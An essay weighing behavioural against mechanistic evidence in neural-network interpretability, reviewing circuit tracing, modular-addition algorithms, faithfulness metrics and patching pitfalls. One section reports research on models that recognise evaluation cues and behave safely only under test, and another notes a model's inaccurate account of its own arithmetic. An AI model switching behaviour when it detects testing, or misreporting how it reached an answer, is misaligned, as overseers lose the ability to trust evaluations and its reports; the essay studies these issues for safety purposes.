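# Behavioural and mechanistic explanations of neural networks: which should be believed first?

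## What are behavioural and mechanistic explanations, and what would it mean to rank them?

A neural network is a program that learns its task from examples. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside it, the weights, until its outputs are good enough. Nobody specifies the steps the trained network should take to get from an input to an output, so researchers have to study it to explain what it does, much as they would study an animal or a brain. A behavioural account explains the network in terms of its inputs and outputs, including how the outputs change when the inputs vary. A mechanistic account explains it in terms of its internal parts and the causal steps by which they produce its outputs. The two accounts often support each other. When they conflict, researchers need a way to decide which to trust more, and they disagree about how to do this.

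### The case of 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method taught in school.

The researchers also looked inside the language model, which passes text through many layers of simple units. The model's weights are fixed after training, but the values of its units, called activations, depend on the input. Because single units tend to respond to many unrelated things, the team trained an easier-to-interpret replacement for part of the network, built from 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers take to represent something, such as a concept or a property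 of the input. To find out what the arithmetic features represented, the team recorded their activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers between 0 and 99. One feature responded when a number ending in 6 was added to a number ending in 9.

The team traced how the features influenced one another and found two parallel paths. One approximated the size of the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits to get a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. Linked features like these form a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular task. Nothing in this circuit corresponded to carrying a 1.

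Lindsey and colleagues repeated the tracing on the conversation itself and found the same features at work as when the model was given a bare sum. They explain the mismatch by proposing that the model learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, is more cautious and says only that the mismatch "may reflect" this.

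A traced path is only a hypothesis until researchers test it with an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or to internal activity made to see what it causes. The team found that the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active on an academic citation, where the model had to supply the publication year of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. The model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as the feature's proposed role implies.

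The researchers acknowledge gaps in this account. The circuit describes the stand-in, which reproduces the original network imperfectly and leaves out how the network moves information between positions in the text. The method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They consider the effect of interventions on the model's actual outputs their most important check, so even this mechanistic account rests partly on behaviour.

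### What behavioural study includes

The answer 95 alone gives very little evidence of how the model reached it. Anthropic lists two other possible methods, a memorised table of sums and the schoolbook procedure, and the answer fits both as well as it fits the two paths. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the same evidence fits several incompatible explanations.

Judging behavioural study by one answer would be unfair, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines behavioural interpretability as studying a model as a black box, through pairs of inputs and outputs on a finite test set. That definition covers both benchmark scores and controlled experiments in which the researcher chooses inputs to distinguish one explanation from another. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) treats prompting and mechanistic work as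 two approaches to a science based on intervention.

Work on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, provides a good example of a behavioural explanation. Training on text rewards a model for predicting likely words, which suggests that it should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that ought to make no difference. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this idea. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, and 17% of the time when it was 29. On a simple cipher, it scored 51% when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. These results showed that GPT-4 was doing something other than plain counting, without anyone examining the inside of the network. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language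 Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), later models that reason at length before answering do much better on such tasks, but the probability of the answer still affects their accuracy.

Behavioural measures can also disagree with each other. Ku and colleagues adapted a psychological test of word association and found that GPT-4 often linked the name Julia with home and wedding, and Ben with office and salary. But when asked directly whether women are poor managers, it gave a cautious answer and advised against stereotypes, so the direct question alone would not have revealed these associations.

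The same caution applies to anything a model writes about itself. Its explanation of its own reasoning is another output, and the accuracy of that explanation has to be tested separately. Such reports are sometimes accurate. Anthropic found that when the model worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, features for the intermediate step it described were active. But Anthropic found no trace of a calculation when the model claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number.

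In the addition case, then, the mechanistic evidence overturned the model's self-report but not the behavioural finding that it adds 36 and 59 correctly. A behavioural researcher who tested many sums and studied the errors might also have come to doubt the model's account of carrying, though that would have been slower and probably less conclusive.

### Marr's levels, and why they do not settle the matter

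Much of the literature uses three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982 for understanding a system that processes information. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine computes (here, addition) and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents numbers and the steps it follows, for instance adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The implementation level covers the physical device, which could be gears or silicon. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it matches a cash register at the computational level but differs at the other two.

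Psychologists have long used behaviour to work out algorithms, so behavioural accounts don't belong only at the top of this scheme, with mechanistic ones at the bottom. He and colleagues come close to that division when they label the top level "computation/behavior". Ku and colleagues give an example of inferring an algorithm from behaviour, using models that process images. These models easily find an object that differs from everything around it, but when the target is a combination of properties, such as a red square among red circles and blue squares, they do worse as the display fills up. People show the same pattern when they process many items at once, and the researchers infer from the models' outputs alone that the models also process many items at once.

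Researchers also disagree about which level circuits belong to. Ku and colleagues assign them to the implementation level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reserve that level for matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them. They argue that we already know essentially everything about these, and that mechanistic research seeks explanations at the two levels above. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) distributes research on explaining these models across all three levels. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network's algorithm is hard to separate from its implementation, which partly explains the disagreement.

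The simplest solution is to use the two vocabularies for different purposes. "Behavioural" and "mechanistic" describe where the evidence for an account comes from and what the account is built of, while Marr's levels sort claims by what they are about. For example, the claim that a model carries the 1 when adding is algorithmic, and both outputs and activations bear on it. Confusing the levels can also make compatible claims seem to conflict. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that this happened in a dispute over whether networks trained on clock-style arithmetic all learn the same solution. It finds that their circuits differ but share a more abstract algorithm, an instance of what philosophers call multiple realisation.

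### How much evidence there is of each kind

van Duijn and colleagues divide the evidence in a way that fits the practice of the field better. They separate the behavioural level (what the model does), the representational level (what information its activations encode) and the mechanistic level (whether the model causally uses that information). Their example is a classic test of whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs. Someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is out, and the question is where he will look for it.

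At the behavioural level, researchers score the model's answer. A correct answer could come from tracking Maxi's belief or from having seen the test in the training data, and changing the story, say by giving the cupboards transparent doors, helps to distinguish the two. At the representational level, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from the model's internal activity, and check whether it can recover where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it actually is. Probe results can mislead because a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model, and because a model may encode information that it never uses. Mechanistic evidence addresses the second problem. One method is steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activity to change its output. If steering the encoded belief from blue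 to green makes the model answer that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, then that encoding probably helps to produce the answer.

The textbook also rates how much research has been done at each level on five capacities of language models. Here "world models" are internal representations of surroundings, such as a game board, and "theory of mind" is the ability to track what others believe.

| Capacity | Behavioural | Representational | Mechanistic |
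|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of language | extensive | growing | sparse |
| World models | growing | growing | growing |
| Theory of mind | extensive | sparse | sparse |
| Self-knowledge | growing | sparse | sparse |
| Consciousness | sparse | hardly any | sparse |

van Duijn and colleagues conclude that behavioural evidence dominates everywhere. Their own grades are a little less lopsided than that, since world models come out level. For agents, meaning language models that software connects to tools and to one another, the imbalance is much starker: the mechanistic column is empty for all five capacities. They nonetheless hold that the strongest evidence for claims about cognition is mechanistic.

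The scarcity arises because mechanistic work needs access to a model's weights, which limits most of it to small models and narrow tasks unless the developers of large models do it themselves. The grades therefore measure how much work people have been able to do, and don't directly show which kind of evidence is more reliable.

### Four things "priority" can mean

Saying that one kind of explanation comes first can mean at least four things, and people who argue about it often switch from one meaning to another.

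Causal priority concerns what produces the behaviour. Nobody disputes that a network's internal activity produces its outputs, but this does not by itself make evidence about internal activity better than evidence about behaviour. Anyone can read the answer 95 off the screen, while finding the two paths required an approximate stand-in for the network, human labels and a lot of pruning.

Explanatory priority concerns which account gives the better understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that understanding what a model does requires knowing its internal mechanisms. They distinguish an explanation that yields the same outputs as the model (behavioural faithfulness) from one whose steps match the steps inside it (explanatory faithfulness). For example, schoolbook addition gives the same output as the model for 36 + 59, but its steps don't match the model's.

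Following Marr, He and colleagues recommend studying behaviour first, just as a student of bird flight should begin with aerodynamics and leave the material of the feathers for later. This advice is about the order of research, so someone can accept it and still reject a behavioural account later if a circuit contradicts it.

One kind of evidence has epistemic priority over another if we should trust it more when the two conflict. The debate over behavioural and mechanistic explanations is mainly about this kind of priority. Inferring it from any of the other three kinds requires a further premise about how reliable the methods are, which has to be settled by experiment.

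Two explanations also conflict only if they answer the same question, and four questions about a model are easily confused. The first is what the model did. It answered 95 for 36 + 59, and a record of the output is nearly all one needs to establish that. The second is what it would do with other sums or in other settings, and any answer goes beyond the cases already seen. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute those outputs very differently, one by a robust method and the other by a brittle shortcut, and that difference can matter a great deal once conditions change. The third is how the model does it. The account of the two paths and the mistaken self-report are both about this, which is why they conflict. The fourth is why the model does it, which can be a question about training history, such as how often "30" appears in ordinary text,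 or about goals, if the model has any. An account that answers one of these questions well can be poor evidence on another.

We can distinguish three positions on epistemic priority. Mechanistic priority holds that when the two kinds of evidence conflict, evidence about the internal computation should prevail, because that computation produces the behaviour. The autonomy of higher levels holds that accounts above the level of circuits can be true and well supported in their own right, and should not automatically be revised to fit lower-level accounts. Question-relative ranking holds that neither kind of evidence outranks the other in general, and that each should count according to its reliability on the question asked. Barez and colleagues lean towards question-relative ranking. They match behavioural tests to monitoring and triage, and mechanistic analysis to cases where someone needs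 to know causes, though they also think that mechanistic analysis supports the strongest claims.

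## Why think mechanistic evidence should outrank behavioural evidence?

People who give mechanistic evidence priority usually begin by arguing that behavioural evidence is limited because very different computations can produce the same outputs. They add that researchers can inspect a neural network far more thoroughly than a brain, and that a model able to recognise a test may behave differently during it. These points are mostly right, and they make a good case for looking inside networks, but they don't by themselves show that mechanistic evidence should outrank behavioural evidence.

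### Outputs that fit several explanations

Behavioural tests are finite, so they do not determine what a network would do with inputs nobody has tried. Even if researchers could record the network's output for every possible input, they could not tell from those outputs alone which algorithm had produced them.

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how it is produced. He imagined a machine taking the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Programmers have listed every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, since the vocabulary and the time are both limited. When the judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a conversation that begins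 with it and sends back the second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine picks from the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It would answer sensibly whatever the judge typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He would still count Martians as intelligent if they behaved like us but their minds worked quite differently. He claims only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up stored replies, rule intelligence out. Replying in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the lookup machine lacks intelligence, but he attributes this to the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Whoever is right about intelligence, the case for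 mechanistic evidence needs only the less contentious point that a lookup table and a thinking person could give the same replies by different steps.

No actual language model could be a pure lookup table. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ different hundred-word conversations, and even if only a tiny fraction of these were sensible, no physical memory could hold them. Partial memorisation is a more realistic worry. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that a single copy of a benchmark in the training text can inflate a model's score on it.

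*Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to language models. It responds to Bubeck and colleagues (2023), who gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychological research and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski points out that when a child passes such a test, we rely on more than the behaviour to infer intelligence. We also know that the child's brain resembles an adult's and has the same evolutionary history, which makes it unlikely that the child is just a very good mimic. We have no such background knowledge about GPT-4, which learned from a vast amount of internet text, so the same test result is weaker evidence about a language model than about a child.

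One of Grzankowski's examples of misleading performance is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. Investigators questioned Hans with and without a crowd, with and without blinkers, and with different people asking. They found that his success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer, and concluded that he was picking up unintended cues. Grzankowski uses the case to show that it matters how a task gets done. But the investigators reached their conclusion by varying the inputs, without examining the horse's brain, so the case illustrates what careful behavioural work can achieve as much as what careless work can miss. Grzankowski thinks that language models do show some real sparks of intelligence, but he bases this on evidence about their internal activity.

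### The Clock and the Pizza

A small arithmetic task shows the same problem in real networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock because the count restarts after 12. In their version, the count restarted at 59. A researcher can check the network's answer for all 3,481 possible pairs of numbers, so the only open question is which algorithm the network uses.

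The networks they analysed most closely place the numbers 0 to 58 around a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number from 1 to 58 that sets the spacing. In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers, much as one adds hours by turning a clock hand. It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Because 59 is prime, this happens only when c is the correct answer.

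In the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies inside the circle, at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre. It is near the edge when the two numbers are neighbours on the circle, and near the centre when they are almost opposite each other. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which pair of thin slices of the disc contains the midpoint. The score for answer c is now

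|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor contains a and b but not c, so for any given pair of numbers it multiplies the scores of all 59 answers by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. The order would be lost only if the factor were zero, which would require the two numbers to be exactly opposite each other on the circle. That can't happen with an odd number of evenly spaced points. The two formulas therefore choose the same answer for all 3,481 pairs. Trained networks usually add up the scores from several circles with different values of k, and the correct answer has the highest total because it scores highest on every circle.

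The scores differ, however. With k = 1, for example, the Clock formula gives the correct answer a score of 1 for both 24 + 25 and 10 + 39, which each make 49. The Pizza formula gives it almost 1 for 24 + 25 but only about 0.03 for 10 + 39. Anyone who can read the scores, and not just the top answer, can therefore tell the two algorithms apart without looking inside the network.

Zhong and colleagues did this with two networks. One was a small standard transformer, the design behind most language models. In the other, they held constant the attention mechanism, which normally controls how information moves between positions in the input. They measured how much the correct answer's score varied among pairs the same distance apart, as a share of its overall variation. This share is typically above 0.4 in Clock networks and below 0.4 in Pizza networks. It was 0.85 in the standard transformer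 and 0.17 in the constant-attention network. After they reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues also used a measure that requires access to the network's internals. It compares how the scores respond to slight changes in the network's representations of the first and second numbers. The responses should match in a Pizza network but generally not in a Clock network. Their similarity was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the standard one. When the measures conflict, Zhong and colleagues treat the one based on scores alone as decisive for identifying a Pizza, and use the internal one to rule out a Clock.

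A tester could tell the Clock and Pizza algorithms apart from their scores, but not from their top answers alone, even after checking every sum. Explaining the pattern in the scores still required studying the circles inside the networks. Measuring outputs more finely also doesn't fully settle which algorithm a network uses, since it could compute by the Pizza method and then rescale its scores to match the Clock's.

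Later researchers disagree about whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) treats them as different and reports finding the Pizza in its own experiments. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that both are versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the trained networks, each unit responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. Each circle therefore narrows down the answer, and several circles together identify it. The paper reports this pattern in both Clock and Pizza networks, and compares them to different ways of writing a standard search algorithm.

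Everyone in this dispute had full access to the networks they studied. They disagree about how much detail should count when deciding whether two algorithms are the same, and more access would not settle that.

### Complete access to the network

Barez and colleagues point out that the internal states of an artificial network are easy to observe and alter. A researcher can store every weight and activation, run the same input again with a single value changed, and attribute any difference in the output to that change. Neuroscientists, by contrast, can record from only a small fraction of a brain's cells at once, and they can't return a brain to an earlier state to repeat an experiment.

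Zhong and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind by removing circles from the Pizza and Clock networks. The Pizza network got 91.4% of sums right with three circles left and 32.8% with one. With only one, its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between the two numbers, as the Pizza formula implies. The Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance, and it got every sum right with three circles. These results link the internal structure to the behaviour much more firmly than observation alone could.

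But being able to record the numbers exactly doesn't make their interpretation exact. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, had to infer what the arithmetic features in Claude 3.5 Haiku represented. Behavioural researchers also benefit from working on a network, since they can record its outputs exactly and repeat a test as often as they like. The contrast with brains shows that mechanistic research is easier on networks than on animals, but not that it is more reliable than behavioural research on networks.

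Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think it is misleading to separate the two approaches. Mechanistic researchers already rely on outputs to interpret their interventions, and unusual errors can point to a particular algorithm, as the Pizza network's did. Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has one correct division into parts, since the number of features some extraction methods find depends on the researcher's settings. They would judge each division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. If they are right, "the mechanism" may refer to several legitimate accounts at different levels of detail.

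### Models that can recognise a test

A test is informative only if the model behaves in it roughly as it would elsewhere. The model may behave differently if it can pick up cues that it is being tested, and researchers have found that some models can. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises this concern as an argument about alignment, which here means whether a model follows the intended norms in all settings.

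In his framework, a hypothesis about a model specifies the probability of each response, given the conversation so far and any cues about the setting. He makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes only a finite set of conversations.
- The possible hypotheses include some on which the model's responses depend on the cues.
- At least two hypotheses agree on all the tested conversations but disagree on others.

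The probability of a tested conversation is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the model's responses, averaged over the possible cues. Throughout the tests, the model's responses have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, so any given set of test results is equally probable under both. No analysis of the results can therefore do better than guessing between them.

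The proof is valid, but the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The proof also depends little on test recognition, since it would work for any two hypotheses that differ only outside the tests. Recognition matters in practice because, if every test contains the cue, running more tests of the same kind won't expose the difference.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulation in which an agent must cross a grid containing deadly lava. The bridge always has guardrails in the 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids the lava regardless. Another takes the safe path when it detects plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 runs under test conditions, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%. Testing without guardrails would have revealed the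 problem immediately, but the tester would have had to know that guardrails were the cue that mattered.

Santos-Grueiro also built an example from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model made by Meta. He trained it on about 1,500 examples to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. It gave the right label on every new prompt. When he reworded the announcements, it did so in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and usually gave neither label. The experiment shows that standard training methods can create a model that switches its behaviour on cue. But he trained the switch in deliberately, so the result is weak evidence about how often such switches arise unintentionally.

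His analysis also suggests a behavioural remedy, which is to make tests harder for the model to distinguish from deployment. He shows that the probability of any set of actions can differ between the two settings by at most √(2I), where I is the information the model's observations carry about which setting it is in. If tests look exactly like real use, I is zero and there can be no systematic difference, although a finite number of tests may still miss rare failures.

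Evaluators could address this problem by examining internal activations as well as outputs, because two hypotheses that predict the same outputs can predict different activations. In the lava example, the risky agent has to check for guardrails during the test, even though it then takes the safe path. In general, a model can't respond to a cue without some computation that detects it, and that computation has to run during tests too. This is probably the best argument for mechanistic evidence, because the outputs during a test don't reveal that computation.

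This argument has limits. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools can reliably find such computations. Some models also do well in tests and badly elsewhere because they never learned to handle unfamiliar inputs, so there is no hidden switch to find. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole, which takes considerably more than finding one switch.

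### The argument, premise by premise

We can now state the argument for mechanistic priority as follows:

1. A network's weights and input fix the probability of each output, so the mechanism fixes the behaviour.
2. Any finite set of outputs fits several mechanisms, some of which would behave differently on untested inputs. Even a complete table of outputs fits more than one mechanism.
3. A model that recognises tests may behave well in all of them and badly elsewhere.
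4. Researchers can record and alter a network's internal activity, and can thereby rule out some mechanisms that its outputs leave open.
5. Therefore, when an account of the mechanism conflicts with an account of the behaviour, we should believe the account of the mechanism.

Premises 1 to 4 are hard to dispute, and they give researchers good reason to study the inside of a network as well as its outputs. But the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because premise 1 is about the mechanism itself, while the conclusion is about researchers' accounts of the mechanism, which can be wrong about what the network does.

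Premise 1 lets behavioural evidence refute mechanistic accounts. If an account implies that a network will behave in a certain way, the account can't be more probable than that behaviour, and it is false if the behaviour doesn't occur. Earlier researchers had found the Clock algorithm in a similar network. If Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network had also used it, the network's scores for correct answers wouldn't have depended on the distance between the two numbers. They did, so the network's outputs provided evidence against the Clock account.

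The argument also needs the premise that the methods behind the mechanistic account are more likely than those behind the behavioural account to give the right answer to the question in dispute.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer, and both answers seem equally likely at the outset. Whichever answer is true, the mechanistic method finds it with probability m and the behavioural method with probability b, and their errors are independent. If the methods disagree, the probability that the mechanistic one is right is

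m(1 − b) / [m(1 − b) + b(1 − m)].

Suppose a mechanistic method and a behavioural method answer the same yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the mechanistic method is more likely to be right exactly when it is the more accurate of the two. If it is right 70% of the time and the behavioural method is right 95% of the time, the mechanistic method is right in about 11% of disagreements. If we swap the two figures, it is right in about 89%. The mechanism determines the behaviour in both cases, so we can't use that fact to decide which method to believe. Real cases are more complicated, partly because researchers often check mechanistic accounts against outputs, so the two methods' errors may not be independent.

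The values of m and b also depend on the question. If we want to know whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, a tester who sees only the top answers can do no better than guess, so even a mediocre internal method would deserve more trust. But a log of the network's outputs deserves more trust than any account of its circuits if we want to know what it answered in a particular test.

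Better instruments could make the missing premise true of many more questions. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the aim as the equivalent of "a highly precise and accurate MRI" that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He thinks recent breakthroughs give this a real chance of success, but warns that AI as a whole is ahead of efforts to interpret it. Until such an instrument exists, the case for ranking mechanistic evidence first depends on the accuracy of current methods, and circuit analysis has known errors of its own.

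## Can a circuit analysis settle a dispute about what a model does?

Circuit analysis is the usual way to explain mechanistically how a network does a particular task. Researchers find the components that affect the output, work out what each one contributes, and check whether those components can do the task on their own. Nearly every step involves choices about behaviour that affect the result, and more than one circuit can pass the usual checks.

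### The steps of an analysis

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known early example in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. An analysis like theirs has eight steps:

1. Choose a task. Researchers usually pick something the model already does well, which they know from its outputs.
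2. Choose a set of inputs. Wang and colleagues built theirs from templates, changing the names, places and objects. Their circuit explains what the model does on sentences like these and may not explain what it does on others.
3. Choose an output measure. They used the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The probability of "Mary" would have been a different measure, because it also depends on why the model expects a name at all.
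4. Choose a baseline, meaning the activity to put in a component's place when removing it. It could be zero, the component's average activity, or its activity on another input. Wang and colleagues used averages over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about who gave the drink but keeps the grammar, so the circuit covers only how the model picks the right name.
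5. Intervene on the components one at a time and record how much the output measure changes. Researchers call the removal of a component's contribution ablation.
6. Keep the components that matter. This requires a decision about how large a change in behaviour is small enough to ignore.
7. Label the role of each remaining component, using what activates it and what it does to the output. Wang and colleagues called some components "name movers" because they copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the prediction.
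8. Test the result by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking whether the model still prefers "Mary".

Every step except the seventh depends directly on behaviour, and even the seventh step's labels partly describe effects on the output. A circuit analysis therefore can't provide evidence about a network's internals that is independent of behavioural study. If the inputs or the output measure don't capture the behaviour in dispute, the circuit will explain something else.

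Researchers also have to decide what counts as a component. Wang and colleagues used attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and identified 26 of them in seven groups. Others use single neurons, or features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express activity as a small number of active features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons break up a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, although many researchers had assumed neurons were too muddled for this purpose. Two teams could therefore describe the same computation in different units, each with reasonable grounds for its choice.

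### Scoring the circuit

The final test often produces a faithfulness score, which measures how much of the full model's performance the circuit reproduces:

(F(circuit) − F(baseline)) / (F(full model) − F(baseline))

F is the average of the output measure over the chosen inputs, and F(baseline) is that average with everything ablated. Suppose the full model scores "Mary" 4 points higher than "John", the circuit alone scores it 3 points higher, and the fully ablated model scores the two names equally. The circuit's faithfulness score is then 3/4, or 75%.

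Suppose the circuit still scores 3 under a different kind of ablation. If the ablated model prefers "John" by 4 points, the circuit's faithfulness rises to 7/8. If the ablated model prefers "Mary" by 2 points, faithfulness falls to 1/2. In practice, the circuit's score would change too, because the components outside it would send it different activity.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied how researchers ablate the rest of the model when they test a circuit. For example, they removed whole components or only the connections between them, and substituted average activity or activity from another input. The faithfulness scores of published circuits changed a lot with these apparently minor choices. They concluded that a score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit, so a claim that a circuit is "87% faithful"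 means little without a description of the ablation. Wang and colleagues reached that figure with their own version of the score.

High percentages can also hide serious damage to a model's performance. In a discussion under *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024), a researcher posting as leogao warned that comparing sparse autoencoders with a baseline of zero activity gives misleadingly high scores. For example, if a model's prediction error is 1.5, zeroing a layer raises it to 10, and inserting an autoencoder raises it to 2.0, the autoencoder has recovered 94% of the loss. Yet Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time typically made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

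Averaging can also hide a circuit's errors. If the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on each of two sentences, and the circuit's margins are 8 and 0, the circuit is 100% faithful on average even though it doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour on either sentence.

Wang and colleagues therefore added two other requirements, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set out in *Evaluating Explanations*. A circuit is complete if removing any group of its components affects the circuit about as much as it affects the full model. This requirement is meant to catch missing parts. GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when researchers remove the main name movers, so a circuit without those backups would stop working after a removal that the full model can compensate for. A circuit is minimal if every component makes a substantial difference in at least one such test. Ayonrinde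 and Jaburi note that faithfulness, completeness and minimality conflict, so a circuit can't always satisfy all three. Search algorithms usually find only approximate solutions, because checking every possible circuit in a large network would take far too long.

### Many circuits that fit one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the standard criteria pick out a single explanation, using a network small enough to check every circuit. The network has two hidden layers of three units each and was trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

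The team ran every possible circuit as a separate network and kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logical step and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

The same activations can support two readings of what a unit computes, depending on the threshold above which we count the unit as "on". Suppose its activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The unit computes OR if we set the threshold at 0.25, and AND if we set it at 0.75.

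Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places whose activity responded to interventions as an algorithm's steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. When they trained many networks of different sizes, none had exactly one circuit reading. The median number of readings rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, which had only five units in each hidden layer.

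These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. The researchers count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, and two perfect circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing. XOR has only four clean inputs, so there are few cases in which an explanation could fail. When the researchers trained a network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell significantly, at least up to four operations. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

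The result does show that a perfect score can't establish that a circuit is the only explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest candidates still left more than one. They suggest that this may not matter for predicting or controlling the network, since several explanations could serve equally well. But passing the usual tests doesn't guarantee that a circuit excludes a rival account of how the network works, which it must do to overturn that account.

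### Interventions that open an unused path

An intervention can also change a model's behaviour in the expected way, but for a reason other than the one researchers assume. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this happens with activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. Researchers often patch only one direction in the activity, hoping to change one piece of information without affecting the rest.

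Suppose a toy layer has two units. Unit A is 1 when a sentence has some property and −1 when it doesn't, but its value has no effect on the rest of the network. Unit B would change the output if it were active, but it stays at 0 on every normal input. Neither unit explains how the network uses the property.

A researcher looks for a direction that both tracks the property and controls the output, and finds the diagonal on which A and B increase together. The units are at (−1, 0) for a sentence without the property and at (1, 0) for a sentence with it. She moves the first sentence's position along the diagonal to match the second's, which adds 1 to both units and gives (0, 1). B, which was inactive for both sentences, is now active, and the output changes. The experiment has combined A's unused record of the property with B's normally inactive path to the output, but it appears to have found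 where the network stores and uses the property.

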